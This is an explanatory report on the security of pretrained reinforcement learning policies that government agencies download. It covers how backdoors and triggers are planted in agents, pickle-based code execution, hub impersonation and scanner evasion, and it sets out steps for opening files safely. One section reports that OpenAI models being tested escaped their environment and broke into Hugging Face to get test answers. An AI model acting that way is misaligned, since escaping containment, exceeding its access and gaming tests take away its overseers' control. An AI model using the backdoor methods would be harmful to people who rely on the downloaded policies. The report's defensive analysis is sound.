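# Downloading pretrained reinforcement learning models in government agencies: risks and provenance checks

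## Reinforcement learning policies, backdoors and provenance

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation the next one must handle. The software tries actions, a rule scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the software to raise its scores. Researchers have applied these methods to games, robots, driving, network defence and the control of fusion plasmas. Training usually takes a lot of computation, so an agency may download a pretrained model, which somebody else has trained, and either use it as it is or train it further. Whoever trained or later altered that model has then shaped how the agency's system behaves without entering the agency's network.

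The term "reinforcement learning model" can refer to a control policy or a language model. A control policy picks actions for something like a robot, a vehicle or a network-defence tool. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may go through reinforcement learning late in training to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) touches on both. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden manipulation of AI models run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Here the term means a control policy unless a sentence mentions language models.

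### A small navigation task

*Crossing* is a standard practice task from MiniGrid, an open-source collection of small grid worlds. An agent, the software that makes the decisions, must cross a square room to reach a green square in the far corner. A stream of lava with one safe gap runs across the room. The room, the lava and the goal make up the environment. At each time step the agent takes one action: turn left, turn right or move forward. An episode, or one run of the task, ends when the agent reaches the goal, falls into the lava or runs out of steps.

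The state consists of the positions of the lava, the gap and the agent, and the direction the agent faces. The agent receives only part of the state, called an observation, which in this task covers the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. Three numbers describe each square (the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked), so an observation is a list of 147 numbers.

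After each action, the environment returns a single number, the reward. In the lava task, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) when the agent reaches the goal and zero at every other step, including when it falls into the lava. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives on step 20 receives 0.82 and one that arrives on step 80 receives 0.28. In their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto describe the reward as the designer's way of telling the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. This makes the method convenient, but it also lets whoever sets the reward determine the agent's goal.

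The policy is the trained network that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Training repeatedly runs the policy in the environment, records the observations, actions and rewards, and changes the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

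$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the step at which the episode ends and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild incentive to hurry. People who evaluate a finished policy more often quote the episodic return, the plain total of rewards in one run. A high average episodic return means that the policy did well in the conditions that the evaluator ran. It is weak evidence about any others.

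### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is the saved file or files that hold a model's weights, sometimes with code and settings. The contents vary with the software. For Stable Baselines3, a public library of reinforcement learning algorithms, the documentation page Stable Baselines3's *On saving and loading* describes a zip archive with these parts:

- the weights of the policy
- the state of the optimiser, the routine that was adjusting the weights
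- a settings file, with entries such as the learning rate and the permitted observations and actions
- some additional variables, the library version, and details of the computer on which the maker saved the model

The list does not include the reward function, the simulator or a record of the agent's training experience. In Stable Baselines3's loading example, the user creates the environment separately and passes it to the model. A recipient can therefore run the policy, and even continue training it, without learning what the original maker rewarded. Watching the policy act recovers some of that information, but only for the situations the tester thinks to set up.

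### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that somebody put into a model on purpose and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger is the input or event that switches the behaviour on. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, state the two halves of the definition as

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x))$$

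Here $x$ is an ordinary observation and $f_\delta$ adds the trigger $\delta$ to it. The backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ gives nearly the same action probabilities as a clean policy $\pi^{cl}$ on ordinary observations, and nearly the same as the attacker's preferred policy $\pi^{tar}$ on triggered ones.

For many attacks, adding the trigger simply means overwriting part of the observation. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, write the triggered observation $\tilde{s}$ as

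$$\tilde{s} = (1 - m) \circ s + m \circ \Delta$$

where $s$ is the normal observation, $\Delta$ holds the trigger's values, $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is 0 the original number stays, and where it is 1 the trigger's number replaces it. If $s = (2, 5, 0, 1)$, $m = (0, 0, 1, 1)$ and $\Delta = (0, 0, 9, 9)$, the policy receives $(2, 5, 9, 9)$. In TrojDRL, an early attack on agents that play Atari video games, the mask picks out a small square of pixels in the corner of the screen and the trigger turns them grey.

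The formula does not fit every trigger. Some triggers are sequences of observations, or of an opponent's moves over several steps. In-distribution triggers can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings, so an attacker does not need to tamper with its sensors.

The lava task shows how little it can take to make a backdoor. TrojAI's evaluation team trained agents partly in the ordinary room and partly in an altered copy. In the copy, the team created the trigger by multiplying the numbers in the observation by a constant or adding a constant to them. They also gave the agent a positive reward for entering the lava and nothing for reaching the goal. Reese and colleagues call the changed reward the most important difference between the two environments, and often the only one an attacker needs.

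The checkpoint does not include the reward. A clean agent and a backdoored one with the same architecture can have the same set of files, with the same number and shape of weights, and differ only in the weights' values. The attack paper *BACKDOORL* (2021) assumes a user who can recognise a suspicious program structure but cannot find a backdoor in a network's parameters.

### Why a policy differs from an image classifier

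Much of the early work on backdoors concerned image classifiers. In the best-known example, a classifier labels traffic signs correctly until someone puts a particular sticker on a stop sign, which it then labels as a speed limit sign. The classifier labels each image separately, and the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that the effect lasts only while the trigger is present.

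Each action a policy takes changes the situation in which it makes its next decision. If the lava agent steps forward in the wrong place, it ends up in the lava, and no later decision can repair that. *TrojanTO* (2025), a paper on backdoors in policies trained on recorded data, distinguishes attacks that force one chosen action from attacks that aim to ruin the long-run return, whatever the individual actions are. It notes that a single forced action at a critical moment can do irreversible damage.

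Vyas and colleagues report both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker chose, and the drop in episodic return. When they ran TrojDRL on the game Qbert, the agent took the attacker's chosen action only about 33% of the time in triggered episodes, yet its return fell by about 75%. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe, at least when the change in return isn't reported with it.

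A brief trigger can also have a lasting effect if the agent has memory. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a grid full of holes using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. The user wanted the agent to reach the top right corner, while the attacker wanted it to reach the top left. In the run they illustrate, a coloured patch appears in the agent's view only at step 12, and from then on the agent heads for the attacker's corner.

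On a 19-by-19 grid with 19 holes, the triggered agent reached the attacker's corner in 99.4% of 1,000 trials. Without the trigger, it reached the user's corner in 96.2% of trials, compared with 99.5% for a clean agent. When the researchers changed a few of the memory values by hand, the agent switched destination but still avoided holes as well as before, so an observer would have seen it navigate competently to the wrong place.

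The backdoored agent did not always behave normally when the trigger was absent. On a 27-by-27 grid with 27 holes and no trigger, it reached the user's corner in only 79.5% of trials, compared with 99.8% for the clean agent. In an empty 23-by-23 grid, a layout it had not seen in training, it went to the attacker's corner without the trigger. The trigger was also unreliable in the smallest grid with holes, where it worked only 54.9% of the time. Yang and colleagues think that an attacker could reduce false activations by making the agent less sensitive to the trigger, but the agent would then miss some real triggers. The sequential setting therefore makes the attacker's work harder too, and testing in unusual layouts has some chance of exposing a carelessly made backdoor.

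The harmful action may come long after the trigger has gone, which makes an accident harder to investigate. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the agent behave normally until a critical decision comes up. The sensor log from the moment of the accident might then contain nothing unusual.

### Three separate dangers

A downloaded policy can have three problems that are easy to confuse. They need different checks, and a single download can have all three.

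**A model file can run hostile code.** Many checkpoints use Python's pickle format or a format built on it, and pickle can execute instructions while a program loads the file. Those instructions can harm the computer before anyone runs the policy, a risk that is not specific to reinforcement learning. Stable Baselines3 still relies partly on cloudpickle, an extension of pickle, for complex objects such as custom functions, although its format lets users inspect the stored objects without loading them.

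A model file that is harmless to open can still contain a backdoored policy, which has hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) distinguishes these backdoors, which exploit the learning process, from ordinary security breaches, which exploit software flaws. A malware scanner won't detect the backdoor because the policy's weights are only numbers. Ordinary performance tests are also likely to miss it, since the behaviour stays dormant until the trigger appears.

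A downloaded policy may perform poorly without anyone intending harm. Its maker may have trained it too briefly, used a simulator that differs from the agency's real conditions, or rewarded the wrong thing. The natural remedy is to test the policy in the agency's own environment.

A poor policy and a sabotaged one are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Reese and colleagues found that models can learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these "natural trojans" in the same way as planted ones. An agency that discovers a strange failure may never find out whether anyone intended it.

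### Hash, signature and provenance

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the maker publishes the hash of a checkpoint, a recipient can compute the hash of their own copy, and a match shows that the two files are the same.

A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key vouched for a particular file. The maker signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Signing systems for model files automate much of this.

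Provenance is the record of who made a model, what they made it from, and what anyone has done to it since. For a policy, a useful record would cover the reward function, the simulator, the training code and any earlier model the maker started from. The checkpoint lacks most of this information.

A hash or signature is evidence about a file's history, but it does not show how the policy behaves. Yu and colleagues assume an attacker who controlled all of training and a defender who receives only the finished policy. That attacker can publish a correct hash and a valid signature, just as an honest developer can. The checks give the recipient only grounds for ruling out tampering after the maker signed the file, and a known key holder to hold responsible. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend provenance checks as one layer of defence, alongside careful data sourcing, filtering while the model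 runs and continuous monitoring of its behaviour.

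## Why agencies download models, and when training in-house is affordable

Provenance becomes a problem when an agency takes a model, or part of one, from somebody else. Suppose a harbour agency measures the depth of its shipping channels with an unmanned survey boat. It wants a navigation policy that steers the boat along planned survey lines and keeps it clear of other vessels. Twice a second, the policy would set the rudder and throttle based on the boat's position, heading and speed, its radar readings, and the positions that nearby ships broadcast by radio. On a model hub, the agency has found a policy that somebody trained for a boat of similar size.

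### Ways to obtain a policy

Downloading that policy and fine-tuning it would take the least computation. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who download pretrained systems don't need large datasets or computing budgets and get state-of-the-art performance immediately. Within days, the harbour agency might have a boat that steers acceptably and needs only some further training on local currents and traffic. But the agency gives up control, since it did not choose the reward and cannot see which situations the maker trained for.

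An agency that trains a model from scratch controls the reward, simulator, code and logs, so it can write the provenance record itself. But it needs people who can design a reward and notice when the agent has found a loophole in it, and such people are scarce in government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 technical job listings by the US federal government since 2016, of which just under 3% explicitly mentioned AI skills.

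A contractor brings its own specialists and computers. If the contract provides for it, the agency can ask for a particular reward, training records and a retrained version later. But the contractor may also start from a downloaded model. Reese and colleagues list vendors, open-source repositories and further training of existing models as ordinary sources of AI models, and note that the recipient often sees little or nothing of the original training.

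An agency that trains its own policy may still download parts, such as a simulator, a library of training algorithms, or ready-made policies to play the other ships in the harbour. This can save months of programming, and the agency still sets the reward. But Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Fox in the Henhouse* that a pretrained policy can plant a backdoor in the policy being trained just by acting alongside it.

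The harbour agency could also use a conventional autopilot instead of reinforcement learning. According to Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer*, engineers can analyse classical control software mathematically for correctness, but it is hard to reach the same standard for a learned policy. When their team at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) used a learned policy to control a free-flying robot, the policy completed most of its manoeuvres but performed worse than NASA's existing controller.

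### Who trained the policies that governments use

In the best-documented government projects, which are military, the agency's own staff or contractors developed the agents. NRL's scientists trained the robot's policy themselves, using a simulator from NVIDIA and NASA's published model of the robot.

In cyber defence, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funds a programme to develop military networks that defend and repair themselves. According to *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, by the defence company QinetiQ, the consultancy Frazer-Nash delivers the agents, while QinetiQ and its partner QTSL provide the training environments and evaluate the results. The programme's conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024), also has contributors from BAE Systems, BMT and Applied Data Science Partners. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats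 and workforce gaps* reports that the company applied Dstl's test process to agents that a third party had trained. Testing such agents is much like testing a downloaded model, except that the tester can question the maker.

Dstl has also sought programmers to help an internal team review emerging open-source reinforcement learning tools, according to a contract document titled *Python Developers to Support the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project*. The same programmers were to work on a shared practice environment for the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The contract is at most evidence of in-house work with downloaded parts, because the tools are for training policies and are not trained policies themselves. Since 2024 Dstl has had a formal agreement on AI and cybersecurity with Canada's defence department and DARPA, the Pentagon's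 research agency, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025).

DARPA's air combat work relied on contractors too. Eight teams competed in its AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest that ended in August 2020. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and a set of opponents, the most advanced of which learned by self-play, without human input (DeMay, 2024). DARPA then hired Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and PhysicsAI to develop agents for fights between several aircraft (DARPA, 2020). In December 2022, agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory flew a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA does not say how each agent was trained,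 so some may not have been reinforcement learning policies.

*Deep Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the abstract of a 2024 talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes backdoored agents for fusion control in a simulation of KSTAR, a Korean research reactor. The abstract is not evidence that the reactor's operators run a downloaded policy.

### Do agencies download pretrained models?

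There is little public evidence on how often government agencies download reinforcement learning models. The Black Hat abstract states that training is "typically outsourced or even downloaded from the Internet", but gives no figures. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence science agency, call the use of third-party policies in training common practice and cite more than 2.6 billion downloads from Hugging Face. That total is for pretrained models in general and does not show how many were control policies or how many went to governments. The works they cite on sensitive uses, such as driving and automated trading, date from 2017 or earlier, before Hugging Face became a large model hub.

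Government inventories do not reliably show whether an agency downloaded a model or trained its own. US civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year, and GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to report whether they bought a system from a vendor or developed it under contract or in-house, but not where the weights came from. If the harbour agency fine-tuned a downloaded policy, it could truthfully answer "in-house". It could name the original model in the free-text field on training data, but it would not have to. The Department of Energy's *DOE Agency Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2022) did include a column for whether the agency had trained the system.

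The inventories also omit many likely uses of reinforcement learning. OMB exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, along with most basic and applied research. Agencies may report commercial AI tools for network security collectively, so a purchased cyber-defence agent might appear only as one line in a list. The totals can change greatly with such rules. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 in a year, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

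Most inventory entries for 2025 have no details about who developed the system. Among the roughly 1,600 that do, Brookings found that contractors had a part in about 63%, and in 72% of those in full use. If agencies depend on downloaded policies, contractors may therefore have downloaded many of them without the inventories recording it. Agencies can also get policies from one another, because OMB has told them to reuse one another's data, models and code. An agency that gets a policy this way knows who sent it, but the sender may have downloaded it too.

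Government use of open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, is much better documented. Lambert (2025) reports in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* that some teams at Britain's Department for Business and Trade had used open-source models through platforms such as Hugging Face. The department then set up larger models on its own isolated platform, initially testing them with 15 users. In the United States, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, arranged government-wide access to Meta's Llama models (GSA, 2025). Britain has also revised the template for its public register of algorithms to suit pretrained models better, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in Government, 2025).

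Lambert and GSA both stress control over data, which stays inside the government's systems when an agency runs the model itself. This is an advantage over a commercial chatbot, but the agency still has no control over what earlier training put into the weights. The case for downloading also applies less well to control policies. A large language model is far too expensive for most agencies to train, but a policy that steers a small vehicle can be tiny, which makes training it in-house more affordable.

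### What in-house training costs

NRL's project is one of the few for which the amount of training has been published. The robot, Astrobee, is a 30-centimetre cube that moves around the International Space Station using electric fans. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, which had to fit in less than a megabyte of memory. They ran 10,000 simulated robots in parallel for more than 10,000 training iterations. That is at least 100 million steps, and several times more if each robot took several steps per iteration. At 0.016 seconds a step, 100 million steps would take a single robot more than 18 days of flying. The team had about seven minutes on the station.

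One training run was not enough. A policy that was trained on a wide range of manoeuvres from the start reached its goal in fewer than 10% of simulated trials. Another, whose training began with one easy manoeuvre and moved through 22 levels of difficulty, succeeded in about 92%.

The work took three scientists three months, according to *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025). They already knew the simulator from work on robot arms and four-legged robots, and Astrobee's hardware and software already existed. Chapin and colleagues expect the method to allow new behaviours "in minutes to hours", but three months is a safer estimate for an agency's first project, and even that may be optimistic.

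Suppose, for illustration, that the harbour agency's policy needs 300 million training steps. Training on the real boat, at two decisions a second, would take nearly five years, so the agency needs a simulator. A simple one, which models the boat as a rigid body pushed by wind and current, might run 2,000 steps a second. One training run would then take 300,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours. A detailed simulator that computes waves and radar echoes might run only 50 steps a second, so the same training would take about 69 days.

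Tuning multiplies the training time. With 20 runs, one machine would be busy for about 35 days with the simple simulator and almost four years with the detailed one. If the agency rents 20 machines and starts every run at once, the wait falls back to 42 hours or 69 days, but the agency still pays for the same number of machine-hours.

To convert this to dollars, we assume that a machine costs $3 an hour, a specialist costs $15,000 a month, and training takes nine person-months, as it did at NRL. We also assume that the downloaded policy needs five fine-tuning runs of 30 million steps each and two person-months of work.

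| Illustrative costs | Simple simulator (2,000 steps a second) | Detailed simulator (50 steps a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for 20 full training runs | 833 hours, $2,500 | 33,333 hours, $100,000 |
| Staff for training | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| Total for training from scratch | $137,500 | $235,000 |
| Computing for 5 fine-tuning runs | 21 hours, about $60 | 833 hours, $2,500 |
| Staff for fine-tuning | $30,000 | $30,000 |
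| Total for fine-tuning, before any checks | about $30,000 | $32,500 |
| Amount left for checks before the download costs more | about $107,000 | $202,500 |

The download is cheaper only if checking it takes less than about seven person-months with the simple simulator, or thirteen and a half with the detailed one. The checks include opening the file safely, tracing its maker, designing test situations and investigating anything odd. Ordinary test runs add little to this time, since 10,000 simulated voyages of 1,000 steps each would take 83 minutes on the simple simulator and 56 hours on the detailed one. Searching for a hidden trigger can take much longer, and the agency would have to repeat at least some of the checks whenever it downloaded a new version from the hub.

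The table leaves out the cost of building the simulator, because the agency needs one either way. Without it, the agency could test a downloaded policy only on the water, where it can't safely stage thousands of near-collisions. Once the agency has a fast simulator, the cost of training from scratch is mostly salaries. Training from scratch also removes the risk that an unknown maker hid a backdoor in the starting weights, though one can still enter through the agency's own training.

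Downloading makes the most sense when the simulator is slow or the policy needs far more than 300 million steps. A shortage of staff is a weaker reason. An agency with nobody who can train a policy will probably struggle to check one too, since both jobs need people who can set up a simulator and interpret an agent's behavior in it. Such an agency may do better to hire a contractor, who can explain the reward and the training history, than to download a model from a stranger.

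## How an outsider can reach a model before it arrives, and how to open the file safely

An agency that downloads a pretrained model deliberately brings a stranger's work inside its network. Firewalls and passwords do little to help, because the attacker alters the model, or something used to build it, on someone else's computer, and an employee then downloads the result as part of their normal work. The alteration may happen months before the agency has heard of the model.

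### The stages before delivery

Vyas and colleagues adapt SLSA, a framework for securing ordinary software, to describe the stages a reinforcement learning model goes through between its makers and its users. Different people could interfere at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The maker takes code or an existing checkpoint from a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face | The account that published it, or somebody who takes over that account or its name |
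| Components | The maker adds training libraries, settings files and wrappers around the simulator | A library's maintainers, or somebody who publishes a package under the same name |
| Entity | A person or company assembles the parts | An employee, an anonymous contributor or a firm that trains models for hire |
| Build | A computer trains or fine-tunes the weights | Anybody who can change the reward, the simulator or the training code |
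| Packaging | The maker compresses the weights and settings into a file for release | Anybody who can replace the file or upload an altered copy |
| Deployment | The agency tests the model, runs it and installs updates | The supplier of an update, or of a library that the system loads |

The harbour agency sees only the last row. If the developer of its boat policy started from another developer's policy, that earlier model had its own suppliers, and the hub page may not list them.

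The five earlier attacks that Vyas and colleagues compare all assume an attacker with access to the build stage, which in practice means the maker or somebody who has broken into the maker's computers. Their own two attacks need less access. In the first, the attacker corrupts a library component that stores the agent's experience during training. In the second, the attacker changes some of a finished policy's weights and uploads it again under a similar name. This second attack takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires no training data.

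An honest maker who trains with the corrupted library will unknowingly publish a backdoored policy, so a maker's good reputation does not rule out this attack. Vyas and colleagues add that developers seldom inspect or change such components, because even small changes can spoil training.

### Incidents on model hubs

A convincing name can be enough to get people to download a hostile file. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face, under an account called Open-OSS. Its description was nearly identical to the original's, but it included a program that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. The copy reached the top of the site's trending list within 18 hours and showed about 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Bots had probably inflated the count, so a high download count is poor evidence that a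 model is genuine.

Names that used to be genuine can also become dangerous. If the owner of a Hugging Face account changed its name, somebody else could register the old one, and a program that still used the old name might then download that person's files. Vyas and colleagues include this weakness, called AIJacking, among their real-world cases. The security company Legit Security wrote that it had potentially affected tens of thousands of developers, but that is an estimate of how many were exposed, not how many were attacked.

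Training libraries have the same problem. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a late 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Somebody uploaded a hostile package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. A genuine PyTorch component had the same name in a separate index, but the standard installer gave priority to the public one. The hostile version collected and sent out usernames, network addresses, environment variables (where programs often keep passwords) and files from the user's home directory. Such an attack could affect an agency that trains its own policy as easily as one that downloads a policy.

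Researchers have also found many model files that carry hostile code. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, report more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024 and further discoveries a year later. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes what appears to be the same batch more cautiously, as around 100 "worrisome" models flagged by the software company JFrog. The article also reports that a different team found a vulnerability in one of Hugging Face's security features.

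In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had passed Hugging Face's scanner. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, loading either one gave an outsider remote access to the computer.

These incidents concern models and software in general, but the code that caused the harm would work just as well in the file of a boat policy.

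### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and they had escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers.

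In its later technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise of the production systems to 11–13 July. The agents reached production credentials, limited internal data and four private code repositories, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of servers. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they also accessed five customer datasets, apparently because these had some connection with the test.

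Anyone who downloads models mainly needs to know whether the agents changed any published weights. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, and the later timeline reports no effect on customers' models beyond the five datasets. But Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents did obtain write permissions. Hugging Face also found no unauthorised change in the software it released, though that finding depends on the records it examined.

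Those records covered about 17,600 recovered actions, and the agents were seeking test answers rather than control of other people's models, so models downloaded that week are probably unaltered. An intruder who wanted to change one policy quietly might have left fewer traces. An agency with a copy from before 11 July can compare its hash with that of a fresh download of the same version.

An outsider who finds a model maker's credentials with write access could replace the model without breaching the hub, while the page still showed the right name. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent finding 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirming that the accounts had write access.

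### Why opening a file can run a program

Pickle files can run code when loaded because they contain instructions for rebuilding Python objects, which the loading program carries out in order. One kind of instruction makes Python call a named function with inputs specified in the file. That function might rebuild a table of weights in a legitimate checkpoint, but an attacker could use the same instruction to start a program that connects to the attacker's computer.

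Model files for Keras, another machine learning library, have the same problem as pickle files. Keras lets developers put small custom functions inside a model, and older versions ran that code when loading the file. Smith and Ingram explain that newer versions have a "safe mode" but may still use the old, vulnerable code to open files from older versions. Updating the library therefore does not remove the risk.

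Some models also come with separate Python files that the user is supposed to run. The `trust_remote_code` option lets a loading program run code from the model's page, and Hive Security warns that this allows full code execution. A user who copies the model maker's example command may turn this option on without noticing.

Weights-only formats avoid the problem because they have no place for instructions. The best known, safetensors, stores arrays of numbers as plain data. These formats do not protect against a backdoor in the weights, as Haryati and Zychlinski stress in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026).

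### Opening a checkpoint

Smith and Ingram recommend checksums or signatures, reputable platforms, scanning, safe loading modes and tests in an isolated environment. For the harbour agency's boat policy, the work might go in this order:

1. Check the maker's exact account name through a second channel, such as the maker's own website or published paper. Choose a weights-only file if there is one. Download a fixed version, not whatever the hub currently offers as the latest, and record its hash.
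2. Put the file on a machine that holds no passwords, access tokens or agency data, then disconnect that machine from every network. Hostile code like torchtriton would then find little to steal and have no way to send it. The machine's own software should come from a fixed list of library versions, installed beforehand.
3. List the contents of the archive without loading them, and run at least one scanner. A boat policy needs weights and perhaps some settings. It doesn't need an installer.
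4. Write or obtain a clean definition of the network, and load only the weights into it, with the library's safe mode on and remote code off.
5. Save those weights in a weights-only format and move only that new file to the test system. Afterwards, wipe the first machine.

The fourth step takes some effort because an agency that leaves out the pickled objects in a Stable Baselines3 archive has to recreate whatever it needs from them for fine-tuning. This may take a day for a small policy. If the weights don't fit the clean definition, the maker used a different architecture from the one described, and the agency should find out why before going further.

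Isolation still matters when the file format is safe, because loading programs have bugs too. Converting a model to a safe format does not remove a backdoor in its weights.

### What scanners miss and what they flag by mistake

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with Picklescan, an open-source tool, and with commercial products. Picklescan compares the functions a pickle file would call with lists of safe and unsafe functions. In a disclaimer quoted in the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, Hugging Face calls these lists a best-effort service that is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

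The two models that ReversingLabs found show how a scanner can miss a hostile file. Their maker used an unusual kind of compression, which stopped the standard tools from reading the contents. The pickle data was also damaged in a way that let the hostile instructions run before the loader reached the error.

A user might also never see a warning. Protect AI, which makes a competing scanner, found that Hugging Face showed its warnings on the web page but not when a program downloaded and loaded the model. That test is some years old, but it is a good reason to run a scanner locally instead of relying on the hub's labels.

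False alarms are also common. JFrog cites a harmless test file with the words "THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN" in its name, which the hub's scanners marked as unsafe. JFrog sells its own scanner, so it has an interest in criticising the others. But CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, has also complained on the hub's forum about a warning on one of its own models that it was fairly sure was mistaken.

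Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*, an entry in a public scan database, lists a reinforcement learning policy that plays a practice game as "Suspicious". The reason given for the October 2024 result is that the model contains an architectural backdoor. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* lists the same result for another user's policy the following day.

Both files are in ONNX, a format that stores a network's structure as a graph of operations, together with its weights. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* defines an architectural backdoor as, typically, an extra path through this graph from input to output, which a trigger activates. The alert therefore concerns the network's structure, not behaviour hidden in the weight values. Neither entry identifies a trigger or the action it would cause.

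The alerts are probably false. On the hub, AliSouliman's *ppo-SnowballTarget* has seven files marked suspicious, including an ONNX file whose name gives the training step as 0, before the policy had learned anything. Uploads of the same exercise by juliowaissman, gziz and NiscR also have suspicious ONNX files. All four users are unlikely to have planted backdoors in their practice models. They all used the ML-Agents training toolkit, and the way it exports policies is a more likely cause.

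The hub labels the PyTorch files from the same runs "Safe", but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the label comes from a check of the functions that a pickle file would call. That check would not find an architectural backdoor.

A corrupted export tool could in principle put the same backdoor in every model it exports. However, according to Palo Alto Networks' July 2026 scan, *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, the alert also appears on unrelated models, including one published by NVIDIA. In *security warning on model.onnx*, hugging-joe asked the developers of a language-processing model about a similar warning. They called it a false positive, pointed to their public conversion code, and suggested that the model's unconventional way of computing its output had triggered the warning.

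A policy could also have a harmless extra path from input to output. Some policies take a list of currently allowed actions as a separate input, which skips most of the network and goes straight to the final step. A scanner that looks for such shortcuts might well flag it.

The harbour agency could investigate such an alert fairly quickly, because a small policy has few enough operations for an engineer to trace every path. Palo Alto Networks recommends viewing the graph in Netron, a free program, and contacting the model's maker. Loading the weights into a clean network definition, as in the fourth step above, would also discard any extra path.

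### Hidden triggers outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence that attackers use hidden triggers than that they put code in model files. Reese and colleagues found no coordinated hidden-trigger attacks in the wild. The hub incidents fit that finding, since they involved hostile code, misleading names and stolen credentials. An agency with little time should therefore first make sure it opens files safely.

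The absence of known attacks is only moderately reassuring, because an attack could have gone unnoticed. Hostile code tends to leave traces, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address, but a dormant backdoor leaves none, and few organisations can check for one. Reese and colleagues also found that detection methods that worked for one type of AI often failed for another.

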